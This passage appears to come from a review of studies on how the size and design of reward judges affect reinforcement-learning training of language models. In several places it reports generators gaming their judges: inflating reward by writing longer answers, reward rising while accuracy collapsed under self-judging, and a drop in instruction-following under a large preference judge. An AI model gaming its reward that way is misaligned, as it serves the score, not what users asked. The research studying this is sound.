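The larger judge added 1.6 points with four answers per prompt and 0.8 with sixteen. These gains are modest, but enlarging the judge was a better use of compute than sampling more answers. If the judge reads each answer once, the compute per token is $5N + R$, which is 54 with the small judge and 77 with the large one. With four answers per prompt, moving to the larger judge raised the compute needed to train the generator by about 43%. Quadrupling the number of answers raised it by 300% and improved the score by only 1.1 points.

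On AlignBench, a benchmark of Chinese chat answers, the generator trained with the smaller judge was clearly better than the one trained with the larger judge. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger judge had fitted the noise in the preference labels. AlignBench was their only test of general preference alignment, so their evidence for larger judges comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers.

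They also varied the generator's size. With a 32B judge, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9B generator to 1.9% for a 200B one. With a 200B judge, the gain also shrank as the generator grew, so the cause can't just be that the generator was larger than the judge. A stronger generator has fewer mistakes to correct, and those that remain may be harder to detect. The smaller gain doesn't make the larger generator a worse choice, because that generator starts from a higher level.

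NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of judges, training scalar reward models with 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters on 82,000 preference pairs and using each to train the same 7B generator. The judges' RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0% to 93.2%, 93.6% and 95.2%. The generator got its best Arena-Hard results, after an adjustment for style, when trained with the 72B judge, which was about ten times its size.

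The smallest judge was easier to exploit. The generator trained with it raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, and its Arena-Hard score dropped substantially after the style adjustment. With the 72B judge, answer length stayed much more stable, and the generator scored about three points higher on AIME 2025 than the one trained with the 7B judge. The judge's size changed code results by less than one point.

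Simple changes to the training method partly made up for the 7B judge's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues limited its scores to a range from −1 to 1 and changed how the loss averages over tokens. Training then stayed stable for 950 steps instead of 350, and the style-adjusted Arena-Hard score rose from 43.1 to 45.8. Training with the 72B judge was stable without these changes. It therefore makes sense for a developer with a small judge to try such changes before paying for a larger one.

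They also used the 72B judge to train two larger generators, which allows a rough comparison of the judge's effect with that of a bigger generator:

| Generator | Arena-Hard before training with the judge | Arena-Hard after |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 71.7 | 89.9 |
| 14B | 76.9 | 93.1 |

Training the 8B generator with the judge raised its score by about 18 points, while moving to the 14B generator without this training added only five. This comparison is limited because the two options differ in cost and an LLM graded the answers. The same training also cut the 8B generator's score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 66.3% to 45.5%, so even a very large preference judge can reward answers that people seem to like while the generator stops doing exactly what they asked. A later stage of training on instructions that a program could check repaired the drop.

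### Which model, apart from its size

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) compared different judges and generators, mostly small ones, on grade-school mathematics. The judge reads a solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward is the log of the probability it gives to "Yes". The study first trained five generators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Gemma families, which differ in more than size, with one fixed judge. It then trained a single generator, Qwen3-4B-Base, with different judges. Changing the generator had a large effect on accuracy, and changing the judge had a smaller one.

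Rentschler and Roberts compare the accuracy that each generator reached, not its gain over its own starting point, so the comparison doesn't separate improvement from starting ability. If one generator improves from 30% to 90% and another from 5% to 65%, both gain 60 points, but their final accuracies still differ by 25 points. Runs that change only the judge all start at the same accuracy, so they lack this source of variation. The finding supports choosing a good generator to begin with, but it doesn't show that generators differ more than judges in how much training improves them.

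The judge also mattered more as training went on. With the SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 judges, accuracy peaked and then declined. When Qwen3-4B-Base judged its own answers for long enough, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the rewards from four different judges didn't prevent the collapse, but showing the judge the correct answer for 1% of the prompts largely did. A few reliable labels may therefore protect against overoptimisation better than a larger judge or several judges, though this experiment used problems with definite answers.

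Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, kept a 0.5B generator fixed and varied only the model that supplied the reward. The reward for each token is the log of the probability that this second model gives it, so the generator learns to write what the second model finds likely. LLM graders then compared the trained generator with its untrained version and with Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size:

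| Source of the reward | Win rate against the untrained generator | Win rate against the instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Model with random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| Weakest results with real models | above 59.2% | above 25.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, the largest model | 70.0% | 34.0% |

More capable models generally gave better results, but size alone didn't determine how they ranked. Using a 1.5B model from the generator's own family brought no further gain. Even a meaningless reward brought some improvement, as in the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

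This method is close to the on-policy distillation that Thinking Machines tested. The reward is the distillation grade without the term for the generator's own probabilities. A larger model may therefore help because its writing is better to imitate, not because it is better at judging. Even with the best source of reward, the generator lost about two-thirds of its comparisons with the instruction-tuned model, so Qwen's ordinary training had improved a generator of the same size more than any of these rewards did.

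### A small judge that beat a larger one

A judge's design can matter more than its size. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested judges that check answers to science questions against a list of criteria. Their small judges are probes. A frozen language model processes the question, the answer and one criterion, and a simple trained classifier uses the model's internal activations at the last token to estimate the probability that the answer meets the criterion. GPT-4o labelled the 500 answers used to train the classifier, which cost about $2.43.

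Probes built on Qwen3 models of four sizes then trained a 4B generator with GRPO. Xie and colleagues compared them with an untrained 8B judge that writes its verdicts. GPT-4o graded the results:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (F1) | Generator's final score |
|---|---|---|
| No training with a judge | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
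| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7B probe trained the best generator, and the 8B probe trained the worst, even though it agreed most closely with GPT-4o on fixed answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored too many answers near the maximum, leaving little reward variance for GRPO to use. A better-calibrated 8B probe might therefore do well, so the result isn't evidence that small judges are better in general.

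The 1.7B probe took 2.3 hours to judge, compared with 25 hours for the 8B judge, because the probe doesn't write anything. Total training time fell by much less, from 11.2 to 8.9 hours, because the judges ran in parallel and the generator still had to write its answers and be trained on them.

The comparison with the 8B judge is biased towards the probe, because GPT-4o both supplied the probe's training labels and graded the generators, whereas the 8B judge received no labels. The same 500 labelled answers might have improved the 8B judge too. Members of the research team compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and they preferred the probe-trained generator 72 times. But the other answers in those pairs came from the untrained generator, so people never compared the probe's results with the 8B judge's.
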